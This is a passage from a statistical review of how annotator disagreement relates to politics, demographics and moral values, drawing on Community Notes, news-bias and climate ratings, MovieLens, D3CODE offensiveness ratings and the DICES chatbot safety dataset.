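The fit is weakest in Israel and Japan, and is at least 0.775 in the other eleven countries. Left–right position alone fits poorly in Israel, Argentina and Brazil, and in Argentina the anti-elite scale fits much better. So the factor follows a country's main political divide, which is often but not always between left and right.

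In the US Congress, the sign of a note's factor closely matches the party of the member who wrote the post. About 95% of notes under Republicans' posts have a negative factor, and about 95% of those under Democrats' posts have a positive one. The AUC is lower for American accounts in general, which suggests that less partisan people are harder to classify.

Many raters also write notes, and X's data include the news outlets they cite. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the political bias of 109 American outlets, as assessed by the media-rating company Ad Fontes, with the average rater factor of the people who cited each outlet. The correlation was 0.744. This is a correlation between averages, so it probably overstates how well the factor would predict one rater's politics.

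### What the match shows

This model uses no text, unlike the language model that wrote value profiles for OpinionQA, so the political pattern must come from how people rate.

But most of what they rate is political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classify 65% of the posts as news and social issues, and these attract 77% of the ratings. A model with one factor captures whichever division among raters reduces prediction error most, and with this material that division was likely to be political. If the posts were mainly about football, the same model would presumably sort raters by the club they support.

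Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give the example of two raters with opposite politics who support the same football team. The model would treat their agreement about a football post as agreement across a political divide. This might be one reason why 18.5% of non-political posts with notes have one that reached helpful status, compared with 11.9% of political posts. Other possible reasons are that people agree more about non-political subjects, or that they delete political posts more often after a note appears.

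Raters also choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues report that most ratings are of notes on posts people happened to see while using Twitter, and they cite research showing that raters tend to pick content from political opponents. A rater who mostly judges notes on the other side's posts gives the model much evidence about partisan disputes and little about anything else. The factor therefore describes how people rate the notes they choose, and they might divide less sharply if they rated a random sample.

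A separate problem is that a rater factor of zero may not be politically neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that the neutral point cannot be determined from ratings. In their example, a left-leaning note has a quality of 0.8 and a factor of −1, and a right-leaning note has a quality of 0.6 and a factor of +1. A neutral rater, at 0, gives them 0.8 and 0.6. If every rater moves down the scale by 1 and the two qualities change to −0.2 and 1.6, the same rater, now at −1, still gives the notes −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Every other rating also stays the same, but the right-leaning note now has the higher quality.

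The penalty selects one of these equivalent solutions. Gamba and colleagues show that, if quality is unrelated to political leaning, the penalty puts zero between true neutrality and the average rater. If raters lean right on average, the model's zero will therefore be to the right of true neutrality. The comparison with ideology in 13 countries supports the order of positions along the scale, but it can't show that the middle of the scale is the political centre.

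### A second dimension

Wojcik and colleagues used one factor partly because they had little data. With 3,261 raters, a second factor reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add factors as the programme grew, but the base model still has only one.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one factor is still enough. They fitted the model with zero to three factors on 55.7 million ratings from a July 2026 release and held out 2% for testing. The typical error (root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.377 with intercepts alone, 0.309 with one factor, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The first factor cuts the squared error by about a third, the second cuts the remainder by 12%, and the third barely changes it.

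The held-out ratings come from raters who also appear in the training data, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts new raters' ratings. It also can't show whether the factor predicts ratings better than a group label would, because X publishes no information about raters' party, age or other attributes.

Andreou and Sirivianos also fitted two factors to scrambled ratings, in which any second dimension would be meaningless. The second factor did not improve prediction, but it still accounted for half of the variation in the note factors. A large share of variance is therefore no evidence that a dimension is real. Whether the dimension improves prediction is a better test.

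The second factor might still reflect a note's subject rather than a rater's outlook. To test this, rater factors were estimated without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, frozen, and then used to predict ratings of notes on those subjects. For COVID notes, the error fell from 0.384 with intercepts alone to 0.335 with the first factor and 0.271 with both. For Ukraine notes, it fell from 0.383 to 0.352 and then to 0.282. The second factor reduced the error more than the first on both subjects, so raters seem to differ in some stable way that a single political axis does not capture.

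Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. This would fit the importance of anti-elite attitudes in Argentina, but the label is much less secure than "left–right" is for the first dimension. They had no measure of anyone's trust in institutions. Raters' leniency and their extremeness on the first dimension together explain about 10% of the variation between active raters on the second, and X's regional and language groupings explain 7%. The second factor in the COVID and Ukraine test was also only weakly correlated with the factor they had labeled trust in institutions.

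Whatever it represents, the second dimension is related to which notes the public sees. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided raters on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Adding the second factor to the model would not by itself get the most divisive notes published, because their estimated quality is low with or without it. It would show that raters at one end of the second dimension find these notes helpful, whereas a one-factor model treats them as weakly divisive and low in quality.

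The single axis also describes occasional raters badly. The penalty pulls a rater's factor towards zero unless they have enough ratings to outweigh it, so a rater near zero may be a centrist or may have rated very little. In Andreou and Sirivianos's main dataset of 1.07 million raters, positions on the first axis form a single central cluster, but they form two clusters among the roughly 600,000 raters who have rated at least 50 notes. The busiest 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of all ratings, so the axis mostly reflects the divisions among them.

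## News bias, climate stance and film ratings: clusters described by demographics afterwards

X publishes nothing about its raters' politics, so the studies of Community Notes had to rely on outside data. Smaller datasets often record each rater's politics, education, age or gender, so researchers can cluster raters by their ratings alone and then look up who is in each cluster. The difficulty is that even a cluster formed at random has some demographic profile.

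### Clusters of news and climate ratings

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, applied this method to two datasets. In the first, *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), 784 people in the United States judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. Each person rated 20 of 1,700 sentences, and ten people rated each sentence. Among the raters, 44.3% leaned left, 29.1% were in the centre and 26.7% leaned right. In the second dataset, 398 people labelled sentences about global warming, and 46% of them were Democrats, 28.8% independents and 21.2% Republicans.

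The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the label that each rater gave each sentence. The network receives the sentence and an arbitrary identifier for the rater, but no information about politics or education.
2. Take the network's final hidden states, which are the numbers it computes just before making a prediction. There is one set for each pairing of a rater with a sentence.
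3. Compress these numbers to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
4. Group the points with K-means, trying between 2 and 19 clusters and keeping the number that separates them best.
5. Look up the politics and education of the raters whose ratings are in each cluster.

Vitsakis and colleagues tried six networks and several ways of compressing and clustering their hidden states. On the news data, the combination they judged best overall produced 19 clusters, the most the search allowed, and these were moderately well separated.

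They called a cluster "prototypical" if the purity of its labels differed from the make-up of the whole pool by at least 10 percentage points. Of the 19 news clusters, 7 (36.8%) were prototypical for politics and 4 (21.1%) for education. The climate results were similar, with 6 of 15 clusters prototypical for politics and 3 for education.

### How often chance produces a distinctive cluster

Vitsakis and colleagues give no baseline for these percentages. Many clusters could pass the 10-point test even if ratings had nothing to do with politics.

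Suppose a cluster consists of ten raters drawn at random from the news pool. The chance that exactly k of them lean left is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.443^k × 0.557^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from ten. Adding up the terms from k = 6 to k = 10 gives 24.7%, so about a quarter of such clusters would contain six or more left-leaners and look like a left-wing type. Another 28% would contain three or fewer and look unusually short of left-leaners. Only clusters with four or five would be within 10 points of the pool, so more than half would be distinctive by chance.

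Larger clusters vary less. The table shows how likely random groups of three sizes are to pass the test, first when only the share of left-leaners counts and then when a gap in any of the three political labels is enough to pass.

| Independent raters in the cluster | Left share off by 10 points | Any political share off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 78% |
| 41 | 21% | 32% |
| 825 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

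The last two sizes correspond to two ways of reading the result. If the 19 clusters divided all the ratings evenly, each would hold about 825. If those ratings came from hundreds of different people, a 10-point gap would be nearly impossible by chance, and seven distinctive clusters would be strong evidence of a link with politics. But if each rater's 20 ratings mostly fell in the same cluster, a cluster would represent only about 41 people. Random groups of that size would produce about six distinctive clusters out of 19, close to the seven that Vitsakis and colleagues found.

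The second possibility is real, because the network receives an identifier for each rater and can use it as a shortcut. When Vitsakis and colleagues compressed the hidden states with PCA, or with UMAP set to focus on local patterns, the clusters mostly followed the identifiers or similarities between sentences. They prefer their final clusters partly because they saw less of this problem in them, but they acknowledge that the identifiers may have made it harder to find clusters based on behaviour.

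Their other results show how much cluster size matters. With a different clustering algorithm, one network produced 862 clusters on the news data, all of which had a purity of 1 and counted as distinctive in both politics and education. A cluster containing only one person's ratings always passes this test, unless nearly everyone in the pool has the same label.

Choosing the best combination also raises the figure. Across the 18 combinations of network and compression that used K-means on the news data, the share of politically distinctive clusters ranged from 0% to 36.8%. The published result is the highest of these, although Vitsakis and colleagues also considered how well the clusters were separated.

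Some individual clusters are harder to attribute to chance. In one news cluster, 64% of the labels are left, 33% are centre and about 3% are right, compared with 26.7% right in the pool. A random group of 41 people would include at most one right-leaner less than once in 10,000 draws. In a climate cluster, 66% are Republicans and half have a higher degree, compared with 8.4% of the pool who have one. Either cluster could still have arisen by chance if a few people supplied most of its ratings.

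A cluster can pass the 10-point test even when its political split is nearly even. Another published example, a news cluster, is 37% centre, 32% left and 31% right, and it passes because the left's share is 12 points below the pool's. Its members also disagree about a sentence on transgender women in sport, which appears in the cluster with both the label "biased" and the label "not biased".

### Shuffling the labels across raters

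A permutation test would supply the missing baseline without any assumption about the size of the clusters:

1. Keep the clusters exactly as they are.
2. Shuffle the political labels among the 784 raters, so that each person receives someone else's label and all of that person's ratings carry it.
3. Count how many clusters are now distinctive.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The average count across the shuffles is the number of distinctive clusters expected by chance. The result would be significant at about the 1% level if only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles gave seven or more distinctive clusters, but it would be no evidence of a link with politics if 400 did.

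The labels must be shuffled between raters, because shuffling them between single ratings would treat 20 judgements by one person as 20 independent people and make the baseline far too low. Each shuffle should also be scored on all the combinations, and the highest count kept, to allow for the choice of the best combination.

Even a significant result would describe clusters of ratings rather than people. One person's 20 ratings can fall into several clusters, so "66% Republican" means that Republicans made 66% of the ratings in that cluster. Identifying latent types of people would require a further step, such as averaging each rater's hidden states before clustering, so that each rater belongs to just one cluster.

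### Judgements about sentences are not opinions

Vitsakis and colleagues describe their clusters as "voices", or groups with similar opinions, but raters were not asked for their opinions in either rating task. Spinde and colleagues told people to leave their personal preferences aside when judging bias. For the climate data, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020, *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*) asked raters whether a sentence agreed with the statement that climate change is a serious concern, and recorded the raters' own views on global warming separately.

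This changes what some of the examples mean. One mostly Democratic cluster includes the label "disagree" for a sentence that calls it child abuse to scare young people about climate change. The sentence plainly plays down the concern, so a careful reader of any party could give it that label, though Vitsakis and colleagues treat such labels as signs of the raters' own opinions.

A link between politics and perceived bias is still plausible. Spinde and colleagues found that raters with similar ideologies agreed more about which sentences were biased, especially liberals, although overall agreement was low (0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The clusters add little evidence for the link until someone runs the shuffling test.

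### Rare traits in clusters of sentiment raters

In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 1,481 raters aged 50 and over, who had labelled an average of 41 texts each on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Their model learned a vector for each of the five labels and represented each rater by the average of the vectors for the labels that person had used. Deng and colleagues plotted these averages, judged by eye that there were five clusters, and listed the most common age, gender, politics, education, income and type of area they lived in for the raters in each cluster.

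The resulting profiles are odd. The most prevalent age is 90 to 99 in two clusters and over 100 in a third, whose other listed traits include being nonbinary and not having finished high school. The weighting explains this. To prevent large groups from dominating, Deng and colleagues multiplied the number of people with a trait in a cluster by

α = (number of raters) / (number of raters with the trait)

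A trait that only one person has therefore gets a weight of 1,481. Suppose a cluster contains 300 of the 700 raters in their fifties and the only two raters over 100. The first group scores 300 × 1,481 / 700 = 635 and the second scores 2 × 1,481 / 2 = 1,481, so the list would give the cluster's age as over 100. The score measures how concentrated a trait is in one cluster, and rare traits can easily end up concentrated by chance.

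Deng and colleagues warn that the listed traits may not all occur in the same person. They also conclude that the clusters can be "grounded in actual demographic features", but they give no significance test, and five random groups would also have different lists of traits.

These clusters more likely reflect response style, because a rater's average vector depends only on how often they used each label. Two people with the same count for each of the five labels would have the same vector, even if they disagreed about every text. Deng and colleagues noticed that people who often chose "somewhat negative" also tended to choose "somewhat positive", which suggests that some raters prefer moderate labels.

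These habits help predict further ratings from the same people. BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted them with 47.1% accuracy from the text alone and 64.6% when it also had this average and a separate vector learned for each rater. For new raters, the same additions lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 37.9%. They also didn't improve accuracy for new raters on the four other datasets with many raters. Deng and colleagues did not test whether demographic labels would have predicted ratings better.

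Clusters can also reflect how often people side with the majority. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) learned a vector for each rater in three datasets. Two datasets record whether people found tweets offensive, and the third records whether they found social media replies ironic. The researchers added artificial raters to each dataset, half of whom always voted with the majority and half always against it. The vectors for these two groups ended up far apart, and those for real raters spread out in the same way according to how often they agreed with the majority. The researchers left any demographic explanation to future research.

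### Two clusters of film raters

A study of film ratings gives better evidence for a demographic difference. In *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) used ratings from the film recommendation site MovieLens, selecting 206 people and 50 popular films on which opinions varied. They converted each person's ratings into comparisons between films, which removes much of the response style that affects Deng and colleagues' clusters.

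The Mallows model assumes that each cluster has a consensus ranking ρ, and that a person's own ranking R becomes less likely the further it is from that consensus:

P(R) = exp(−(α/n) × d(R, ρ)) / Z(α)

Here n is the number of films, and d is the total number of places the films move between the two rankings. A higher α means people in the cluster stay closer to the consensus, and Z(α) makes the probabilities sum to one. Zuccato and colleagues infer the number of clusters together with the model's other unknowns. Each person belongs to one cluster, so the clusters are types of people rather than groups of ratings.

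The model produced two clusters, with 124 and 82 people. The mean age is 32.1 in the larger cluster and 26.0 in the smaller. Women make up about 30% of the larger cluster and about 12% of the smaller. The smaller cluster also has more students and fewer executives and managers.

Zuccato and colleagues report no significance test, but their figures are enough to test the gender difference. The percentages imply about 37 women in the first cluster and 10 in the second. If gender were unrelated to cluster, the gap between the share of women in the two clusters would have a standard error of 6 points. The actual gap is 18 points, or three standard errors, and randomly shuffling people between the clusters would produce one that large well under 1% of the time. The age gap of 6.1 years would also exceed two standard errors unless ages had a standard deviation above 21 years, which is unlikely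 in a group with a mean age of about 30.

The film clusters probably differ in age and gender, but they don't closely match either. Most people in both clusters are men. The larger cluster contains about 79% of the women and 55% of the men, so it is the best guess for anyone, and that guess is right 60% of the time overall. Knowing a person's gender doesn't improve this accuracy. Gender explains only about 4% of the variance in cluster membership.

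The number of clusters is also less certain than the model's probability of about 98% for two clusters suggests. A standard method for turning the model's output into a single grouping did not find a meaningful division into two. Zuccato and colleagues used two other methods, which agreed on all but 8 of the 206 people. An older version of the model, which requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, fitted about equally well with two, six or eight.

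To test prediction, Zuccato and colleagues removed one rating from each person so that the order of two films was no longer known. The model gave the correct order an average probability of 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. The older version with two clusters did equally well. Both versions also estimate a ranking for each person from their remaining ratings, so the 0.68 does not measure what the clusters contribute. Zuccato and colleagues did not compare this result with that of a single-cluster model or one that groups people by age or gender.

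## Offensive language in 21 countries: nationality and moral values

The news, climate and film studies clustered ratings first and looked up the raters' attributes afterwards. Researchers studying offensive language have mostly recorded raters' nationality and moral values first, then measured how much of the disagreement in ratings each one explains. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset made for this purpose, with raters from 21 countries who also answered a questionnaire about their moral concerns.

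In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe how they recruited the 4,309 raters and analyse the results. They divided the countries into eight regions, with more than 500 raters in each. The regions include an "Indian cultural sphere" (India and Singapore) and a "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). All the comments were in English, and the researchers accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well.

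The 4,554 comments come from two collections of social media posts that earlier raters had scored for toxicity. Those raters tended to disagree on half of the comments, and another 40% mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion. These comments probably produce more disagreement than ordinary ones would. Each person rated 35 comments, plus five harmless ones as an attention check, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment.

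### Six moral foundations

After the rating task, everyone filled in the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few basic kinds of moral concern but give them different weight. The questionnaire has 36 statements and scores each person from 1 to 5 on six foundations.

Davani and colleagues tested whether average scores differ between regions, and they do on all six. Their test statistics, F, also imply how much of the variation between people the regions explain:

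share = 7F / (7F + 4,287)

Here 7 is the number of regions minus one, and 4,287 is the number of raters with scores minus the number of regions. For purity, F is 203.55, which gives 1,425 / 5,712, or 25%.

| Foundation | What a high scorer cares about | Variation explained by region |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others physical and emotional harm | 5% |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | 2% |
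| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | 8% |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate authority and tradition | 14% |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group against others | 21% |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | 25% |

Even for purity, three quarters of the variation is between people in the same region. Averaged over the six foundations, differences between regions account for about 12% of the variation. Groups of people with similar moral answers should therefore mostly contain people from several regions, although groups defined by purity or loyalty would follow region more closely than groups defined by care.

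### Differences between regions and between people

The average offensiveness score was highest in the Arab countries (1.19, on a scale that starts at 0) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in the Sinosphere and Oceania (0.80 each). Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. They also gave half the raters a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences somewhat but did not remove them.

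These gaps are small next to the disagreement within each region. The largest is 0.39 points, about 0.3 of a standard deviation. To separate the sources of disagreement, Davani and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

rating = overall mean + region + country + rater + comment + remainder

Each term after the mean is a deviation from it. The rater term measures how far a person's scores tend to be above or below those of other people in the same country. Region accounts for 0.7% of the variance, country for 2.9% and the individual rater for 39.5%. The remaining 57% or so comes from the comments and from variation the model doesn't explain.

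With about 150,000 ratings, a difference that explains under 1% of the variance can easily be statistically significant, as in the example of old and young raters at the start. Knowing a rater's region, or even their country, helps very little in predicting how they will score a comment.

However, the 39.5% cannot be read as the share due to values, because the rater term, like leniency in the Community Notes model, covers everything stable about a person's average score. Someone may score high because they find many comments offensive or because they use the upper end of any scale, and the model cannot separate these two causes.

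Countries in the same region can also differ more than the regions do. Raters in China averaged below 0.6, while the rest of the Sinosphere averaged about 0.9 or more, which is above Oceania. Davani and colleagues suggest that the cause might be Chinese norms about language or an unusual pool of raters. Two thirds of the 176 raters in China were aged between 30 and 50, a much larger share than in most other countries.

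With only 21 countries in the data, a single country can change a conclusion. Davani and colleagues tested whether countries that are culturally closer to the United States report less offence. The association was not significant with China included (p = 0.18), but it was significant when China was excluded (p = 0.005). The differences between regions remained whether or not China was included.

### Do moral values explain the regional gaps?

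Davani and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one variable on another into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. In this case, region might affect moral concerns, and moral concerns might affect ratings. The calculation has three parts:

1. Estimate how much the regions differ in the moral score. Call this difference a.
2. Estimate how much the rating changes with each extra point of the moral score among people in the same region. Call this slope b.
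3. Multiply them. The product a × b is the indirect effect, and whatever remains of the regional gap is the direct effect.

For instance, suppose people in one region average 0.4 points higher on care than people in another, and each point of care adds 0.14 to the offensiveness score. The indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056. If the total gap in offensiveness scores between the regions is 0.39, care accounts for about 14% of it.

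Davani and colleagues tested each foundation separately, using each rater's average score. Only care (−0.034) and purity (−0.007) had significant indirect effects. The researchers report one figure per foundation and do not say which of the 28 pairs of regions it refers to, so the minus signs are hard to interpret. In magnitude, the effects are about 9% and 2% of the largest regional gap. Without China, they were larger, at −0.043 and −0.015.

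One would expect small effects from the other results. A moral concern can explain a regional gap only if it both varies between regions and affects the ratings, and neither care nor purity does both strongly. Care has the steeper slope, at 0.14 per point among people in the same country, but hardly differs between regions, while purity differs a great deal between regions but has a slope of only 0.05.

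The method also assumes that b means the same thing everywhere. In most regions, people with higher care and purity scores reported more offence, most of all in the Arab countries. In the Sinosphere, people with higher scores reported less, which Davani and colleagues attribute to the Chinese data. A single slope for all regions averages these opposite patterns together.

A deeper problem is that D3CODE's design doesn't establish whether people's moral values influenced their ratings or the rating task influenced their answers about values. D3CODE is a cross-sectional survey, meaning that the researchers measured everything about each person once, at about the same time. People answered the moral questionnaire after reading 35 often unpleasant comments, which might have made some of them feel more strongly about harm. Region doesn't have this problem, because ratings can't change where someone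 lives.

A third factor could also raise both scores. Religious people might score higher on purity and object more to swearing, without either causing the other. Response style could have the same effect, since people who favour the top of the scale would report both strong moral concerns and a lot of offence. Response style is probably not the whole explanation, because it should affect all six foundations and only two had a significant indirect effect. To establish that values cause ratings, researchers would have to change people's moral concerns experimentally, or at least measure values well before the ratings and control for common causes.

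### How closely moral scores track ratings

Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values play "a far more important role" than geography in perceptions of offensiveness. They support this by splitting each rater's moral score into the average for their country and the person's own deviation from it:

care of rater i = average care in the country + deviation of rater i

A person's deviation from their country's average has a significant effect on ratings, at 0.14 per point. The estimate for the country average itself is larger, at 0.27, but it isn't significant because it is based on 21 countries, while the estimate for individual deviation is based on thousands of people. For purity, both estimates are 0.05. The comparison shows that values matter within countries, but not that national averages matter less.

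The effect within countries is also modest. The standard deviations reported for the highest and lowest regions imply that a single rating has a variance of about 1.8, so the rater's share of 39.5% is about 0.71. If care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which is generous because most people score high on care, care would explain 0.14² / 0.71, or less than 3%, of the stable differences between raters. That is about 1% of all the variance in ratings, which is similar to region's share and smaller than country's.

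The same figures give a rough measure of overlap. The simplest possible latent type is based on a rater's average offensiveness score, with people split at the median into a sensitive half and a tolerant half. People can also be split at the median on care. A 3% share of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, at which about 55% of people would fall into matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. The adjusted Rand index would be about 0.01.

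All six foundations together may well do better than care alone, and errors in the questionnaire would make the link look weaker than it is. Davani and colleagues did not test whether moral scores or nationality better predict held-out ratings. They found that toxicity scores from the Perspective API, a commercial tool for scoring comments, match the ratings of people who score high on care slightly more closely. A single model for everyone can therefore fit one value group a little better than another, even when nobody has used values to train it.

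### Two moral clusters and judgements of "canceling"

An average slope would miss values that make people object more to some comments and less to others. Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, looked for such a pattern in a much smaller group. They collected YouTube comments about six celebrities whom people had tried to "cancel", or shame out of public life, including the author J.K. Rowling, the rapper Kanye West and the influencer Andrew Tate. Raters judged whether each comment attacked or defended the celebrity and how unacceptable it was, from 1 to 4.

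The 57 raters were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. Of the 57, 38 were Italian. They answered an older version of the moral questionnaire, which covers five foundations. Lo and colleagues clustered the raters by these five scores alone, starting with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. They chose two clusters, of 41 and 16 people, based on three measures of how well the clusters were separated. The smaller cluster scores higher on loyalty, authority and purity, the foundations that concern duties to a group.

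| Raters | Number | In the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34 | 11 (32%) |
| Men | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Generation Y | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Generation Z | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| Students | 30 | 11 (37%) |
| Researchers | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Activists | 17 | 2 (12%) |

Lo and colleagues say the clusters are spread evenly over gender and generation, but note that few activists belong to the smaller one. The numbers are too small to support either statement firmly. If the smaller cluster's 16 members were drawn at random from the 57 people, two or fewer would be activists about 7% of the time, and a result at least this unusual in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The 12-point gap between women and men has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it could be zero or well over 30.

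They also found no significant correlation between the moral scores and gender, age or role. With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weaker one that still matters. Only three people belonged to generations older than Generation Y, so the study could barely test for a link with age.

Both clusters gave the comments an average unacceptability of 2.03, but they differed on particular celebrities. The smaller cluster rated comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres 0.22 points more unacceptable and comments about Tate 0.12 points less. It also labelled 21% of the comments about Rowling as attacks on her, compared with 13% in the larger cluster. Lo and colleagues conclude that morality drives disagreement about specific events more than gender or role does.

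We would expect this pattern if moral values worked like the viewpoint term in Community Notes, raising some ratings and lowering others. But the significance tests treat the labels in each cluster as independent, even though each person gave about 35 per celebrity. This can make a few unusual people look like a difference between groups. Raters also saw different comments, since each received 35 of the roughly 350 about a celebrity, so the 16 people in the smaller cluster may have received more attacks on Rowling. Shuffling cluster membership among the 57 people, as suggested above for the news clusters, would account for the repeated labels, and comparing only people who rated the same comments would remove the differences in what they saw.

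### Questionnaire groups and rating types

Lo and colleagues derived their clusters from a questionnaire, so the clusters are value groups. Latent types, such as the value profiles described earlier, are learned from ratings. The two kinds of group coincided in the political surveys, but when people judge comments or chatbot responses, researchers have to measure the overlap.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. In its task, raters label which moral values a text expresses, and a model learns each rater's bias towards or against each label. The paper suggests that raters with similar biases form "annotator types". It also tried replacing the learned biases with a simple ratio:

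preference = (share of the rater's labels that are c) / (share of all labels that are c)

Someone who labels 30% of texts as being about care, when raters overall do so for 20%, has a preference of 1.5. This ratio predicted labels about as well as the learned biases did, although the two were not identical. So the types may mostly reflect how often people use each label, like the clusters of sentiment raters in the previous section. Someone who often labels texts as being about purity does not necessarily value purity.

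Like LoRe, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater a set of weights, but it applies them to the six moral foundations in the newer questionnaire, so each dimension has a fixed meaning. If researchers estimated the weights from a person's ratings, they could compare them directly with that person's questionnaire scores. Someone who says that authority matters a great deal should then also prefer responses that respect it.

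The overlap remains largely unmeasured. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of hate speech with moral labels, records its raters' answers to the same questionnaire, their politics and their personality, but leaves the study of how these factors influence the labels to future work. It has only one rater each for Persian, Italian and English, so in those languages the effect of a rater's values can't be separated from the effect of their other characteristics.

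D3CODE is large enough to test this directly. Researchers could cluster its raters once by their ratings and once by their six moral scores, then use adjusted mutual information to compare the two groupings with each other and with nationality. They would need a method that can compare people who rated different comments, such as the one behind Community Notes, and they would have to subtract each rater's average rating first so that leniency did not determine the types.

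## Chatbot safety ratings: clusters that cut across the recorded groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that ethnicity, gender and age affect which chatbot conversations people call unsafe. Two years later, Sorensen and colleagues sorted some of the same raters into clusters that predicted their ratings well and were spread almost evenly over every recorded group. Both findings can be true because group averages differ much less than individuals do.

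### The conversations and the raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,340 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Between 60 and 104 raters judged the chatbot's last response in each conversation, compared with the typical three to five. Raters could also report their gender, age group, ethnicity and education.

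The dataset has two parts. DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 160 raters from India and the United States, each of whom rated only some of the conversations. DICES-350 has 350 conversations and 104 American raters, all of whom rated every conversation.

Raters answered 24 safety questions per conversation in DICES-990 and 16 in DICES-350, about topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" makes a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule magnifies small differences in how readily people say yes. If the answers to 16 questions were independent, a rater who said yes 2% of the time would call 28% of conversations unsafe, and one who said yes 5% of the time would call 56% unsafe.

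The researchers also excluded about 30 raters as unreliable. Homan and colleagues list frequent disagreement with other raters, odd completion times, and long runs of identical answers among the warning signs. They checked suspicious cases by hand, but the exclusions may have removed some people with unusual views.

### Group differences in a multilevel model

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 verdicts. Their model gives each pairing of a rater with a conversation a score s, which is a sum of several terms:

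s = shifts for the rater's recorded traits + shift for the phase of data collection + rater term + conversation term

P(unsafe) = Φ(s − c₂) and P(safe) = Φ(c₁ − s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, c₁ and c₂ are cut-offs that the model estimates, and "unsure" has the remaining probability. A White man of average age with a college degree has a 6% chance of rating an average conversation from the first phase "unsafe". Raising s by 1 would increase that to 28%.

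The model is multilevel because it treats the rater terms as draws from a common distribution and estimates their spread. It does the same for conversations. It is also Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

The table shows the shifts from the version without interactions. Homan and colleagues publish them in exponentiated form, and the table gives the logarithms of the published values. Positive numbers mean more "unsafe" verdicts.

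| Comparison | Shift in s | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White raters | 1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
| Indigenous and White raters | 0.82 | 0.21 to 1.44 |
| Latine and White raters | 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 |
| Black and White raters | 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| East Asian and White raters | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 |
| Women and men | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| High school or less and college | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.58 |
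| Oldest and youngest age groups | −0.57 | −0.71 to −0.43 |

Age differences and some ethnic differences are clear. The differences by gender, by education, and between White raters and Black or Latine raters could be zero.

A second version lets the effect of ethnicity depend on gender, age, education and phase. Among White raters, women are slightly more inclined than men to say "unsafe" (0.24, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.63). Among East Asian raters, the gap is 0.77 lower (0.08 to 1.46), so women are less inclined than men to say it. By the central estimates, a White man has about a 9% chance of rating an average first-phase conversation "unsafe", a White woman 13%, an East Asian man 7% and an East Asian woman 2%. Homan and colleagues describe East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to say "unsafe", but that number comes from exponentiating the interaction term and is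 not a change in probability.

They also conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other factors. The table contradicts this, since three ethnic groups clearly differ from White raters even without interaction terms. In the second version, each group's basic ethnicity term describes only college-educated men in the first phase, so its estimate is less certain.

The most dramatic findings concern the ten Indigenous raters. In one model, their chance of saying "unsafe" rises from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rises by only 11 points. Homan and colleagues also highlight a large effect of having no more than a high-school education among Indigenous raters. The interval for that effect, −0.23 to 2.75, includes zero, and the estimate depends on only some of the ten raters, so it is at most something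 for a larger study to test.

### The variation that demographics leave

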